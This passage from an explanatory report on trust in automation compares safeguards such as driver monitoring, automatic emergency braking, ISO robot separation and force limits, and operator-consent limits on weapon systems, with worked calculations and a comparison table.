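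It also needs to interpret people's behavior correctly. A firefighter who stops delegating may be too busy to give instructions, and a robot that mistakes this for distrust could interrupt her with an explanation she has no time to hear. Nobody has tested the complete framework. The Bristol experiment with two wheeled robots supports using how closely a person's movements match a robot's as one possible input, but it did not test whether acting on that measure would help.

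### Driver monitoring

A safeguard can limit the harm from misplaced trust without changing what anyone believes. A driver-monitoring system, for example, checks whether the driver is looking at the road, usually with a camera that tracks her head and eyes. When she looks away, it gives her the same alert whether she is sure the car can handle everything or is just bored. If she does not respond, the alerts become more urgent, and many systems eventually slow the car.

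The time limit determines how far the car can travel before the first alert. At 75 mph it covers 168 metres in 5 seconds and 101 metres in 3. But a shorter limit produces more alerts for harmless glances, and drivers who find the alerts annoying may stop using the system.

Monitoring tends to produce the behaviour the system can measure. In the study of everyday driving where hands-off warnings came every 3.2 miles on average, drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but this did not mean they paid more attention to the road. A camera that measures gaze is a better check than a sensor in the steering wheel, though even a perfect camera cannot detect whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it. Cameras can also miss a phone held near the line of sight, or quick glances at a screen, and the NTSB asked Ford to close both gaps after the BlueCruise crashes.

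### Automatic braking and limits on use

Automatic emergency braking has some of the strongest evidence of any protection. In 2025 a partnership between carmakers and the US government reported that 2015 to 2017 models with it hit the vehicle in front 46 per cent less often than similar cars without it. For 2021 to 2023 models, the reduction was 52 per cent. These figures come from real crashes involving all kinds of drivers, including distracted or overconfident ones.

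Even with an average reduction of half, the brakes may not help in the situation where a driver most overtrusts the car. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's sensors identified a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. At 72 mph the car covered about 13 metres in that time, but it would have needed 74 metres to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²). If the brakes had come on immediately on detection, the car would still have hit the stopped vehicle at about 65 mph. Better sensors would have helped more than a system set to brake more readily.

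Designers can also limit where and when a system works. Engineers call the permitted conditions its *operational design domain*, which may cover roads, weather, speed and time of day. With such a limit, users don't need to know the system's weaknesses, as long as the designers know them.

A limit on the use of an automated system has to match the system's weakness. BlueCruise's hands-free mode worked only on mapped highways, and both fatal crashes happened on them. The San Antonio car failed to respond to a stationary vehicle at night at about 75 mph, and restricting the feature to mapped highways did not address speed or darkness. A 60 mph cap would have kept the car below the speeds at which its cruise control did not respond to such vehicles. It would also have shortened the braking distance by more than a third, because that distance rises with the square of speed. The cap would not have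 guaranteed that the car stopped, and it would have made the feature less attractive on roads with faster traffic.

### Distance and force limits for robots

Factories rely on physical protection because a worker's beliefs about a robot can change from one shift to the next. Under ISO 10218:2025, people can work near a moving robot arm without a fence if the arm stops before they reach it or if its force is limited.

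To make sure that the arm stops in time, engineers calculate a minimum separation distance. The 2025 standard took over the calculation from a technical specification that ISO published in 2016, which Marvel and Norcross of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology explained in 2017. In simplified form:

separation = worker's movement + robot's movement before braking + robot's movement while braking + reach + measurement error

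In this example, a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second. The sensors and controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. The worker walks towards it at the standard speed of 1.6 metres per second throughout. The calculation allows 0.85 metres for the worker's outstretched arm, which the sensors may not detect, and 0.1 metres for errors in measuring both positions. The table also gives the distances for a robot arm that moves at half the speed and stops in half the time.

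| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks while the system reacts and stops | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| Arm moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Worker's reach | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Measurement error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Minimum separation** | **2.05 m** | **1.53 m** |

The faster arm has to begin stopping when the worker is 2.05 metres away. If it slows as she approaches, she can come half a metre closer before it must stop, which saves some production time.

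The calculation does not include the worker's trust, so the distance is the same whether she thinks the arm will always stop or has not noticed it. Her behaviour still matters, because the formula uses a walking speed. If she ran at 3 metres per second, she would cover 1.5 metres in the half-second before the arm stopped, 0.7 metres more than the calculation allows.

The 2016 specification set separate force limits for different parts of the body. The limit for a hand that the robot presses against something, for example, was 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load. To stay within such limits, the arm usually has to be light, slow or both. The limits apply to the whole task, not just the arm, because a low-force arm holding a knife can still cut someone.

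Neither protection is enough for a technician who opens the guards to repair a robot, so cutting and locking off the power remains necessary.

### Limits on authority

Organisations can restrict what a machine may do without a person's consent. For example, the Army's Weapon Safe setting prevents Patriot from firing until an operator agrees.

A consent rule protects people only to the extent that the operator rejects bad recommendations, so overtrust can undermine it. If a computer wrongly recommends firing at ten friendly aircraft, an operator who checks carefully and rejects eight of the recommendations leaves two aircraft in danger. An operator who trusts the computer and rejects only one leaves nine in danger.

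A limit that the operator cannot waive avoids this problem. For example, software could refuse to fire into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, regardless of what the computer recommended or the operator believed. But an enemy who learned of the corridor could use it. Strict limits make most sense when refusing to act is safe, as with a robot arm, and are hardest to justify in air defence.

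### Comparing the two approaches

| Method | Best evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cues | More manual work in a storm in an online game | Estimates of how well person and machine perform | A wrong estimate gives bad advice, or people ignore the cue |
| Calibration training | Steadier trust on one question, no gain in performance | Training time for each new team | People know about failures but cannot respond to them |
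| Coordination training | More recoveries from the pilot's failures in simulated missions | Training time for each new team | Crews meet a failure they have not practised |
| Confidence displays | Better trust in drone simulations, conflicting results on performance | Screen space and attention | The display does not distinguish hard tasks from easy ones |
| Trust repair | Small average effect on trust | Little money | An unreliable robot regains trust |
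| Trust satisficing | A proposal without a full trial | Constant measurement of people | The system misreads behaviour |
| Driver monitoring | Drivers respond to alerts | Cameras and nuisance alerts | Drivers satisfy the sensor without paying attention |
| Automatic braking | About half as many crashes into the vehicle ahead | Sensors and some false braking | Sensors detect the hazard too late |
| Limits on use | Mainly engineering analysis and crash investigations | A less useful machine | The limit does not match the weakness |
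| Separation and force limits | Measured stopping times and contact forces | Floor space and slower work | Someone runs, or works inside the guards |
| Authority limits | Accident investigations | Delay | The operator approves everything |

The evidence for automatic braking is much stronger than the evidence for any method of correcting trust, because it is based on crashes rather than choices in a game. But it does not show that protections in general work better than correcting trust. Driver monitoring and authority limits lack comparable evidence, and a large trial of training or cues in ordinary work might find a worthwhile benefit.

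Using both approaches can reduce harm further than either one alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, overtrust doubled the expected injuries from 0.2 to 0.4 because the supervisor missed twice as many dangerous failures. Either correcting her trust or using a barrier that failed half as often would bring the figure back to 0.2. Doing both would reduce it to 0.1, as long as the supervisor and the barrier did not tend to fail in the same conditions.

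However, people may respond to a barrier by paying less attention. If a well-calibrated supervisor learned that the barrier failed half as often and began to miss twice as many failures, her work would be easier but expected injuries would stay at 0.2. Designers therefore need to measure injuries after people have got used to a protection, and not assume that attention will stay the same.

Organisations can also disable the protections they install. Uber had disabled its test car's original emergency braking, and the Federal Aviation Administration had silenced the altitude warnings at Guam. False alarms were part of the reason in both cases, so a protection that intervenes too often may be switched off before it can prevent a rare accident.

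Most protections do little about undertrust. Automatic brakes can act for a driver who ignores a warning, but a worker will not use a reliable robot just because it keeps its distance, and a firefighter will not believe a correct gas alarm just because the machine's speed is limited. In the last two cases, people get the machine's benefits only if they come to trust it more. Protections can help indirectly by making it safe for people to try a machine they doubt and see how it performs.

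What supervisors learn about a machine's reliability depends on whether they hear about the failures that its protection catches. If a barrier silently stops every dangerous movement, the machine seems never to fail, and its supervisor may trust it more as a result. Reports of each intervention can lower her trust before a failure gets through.
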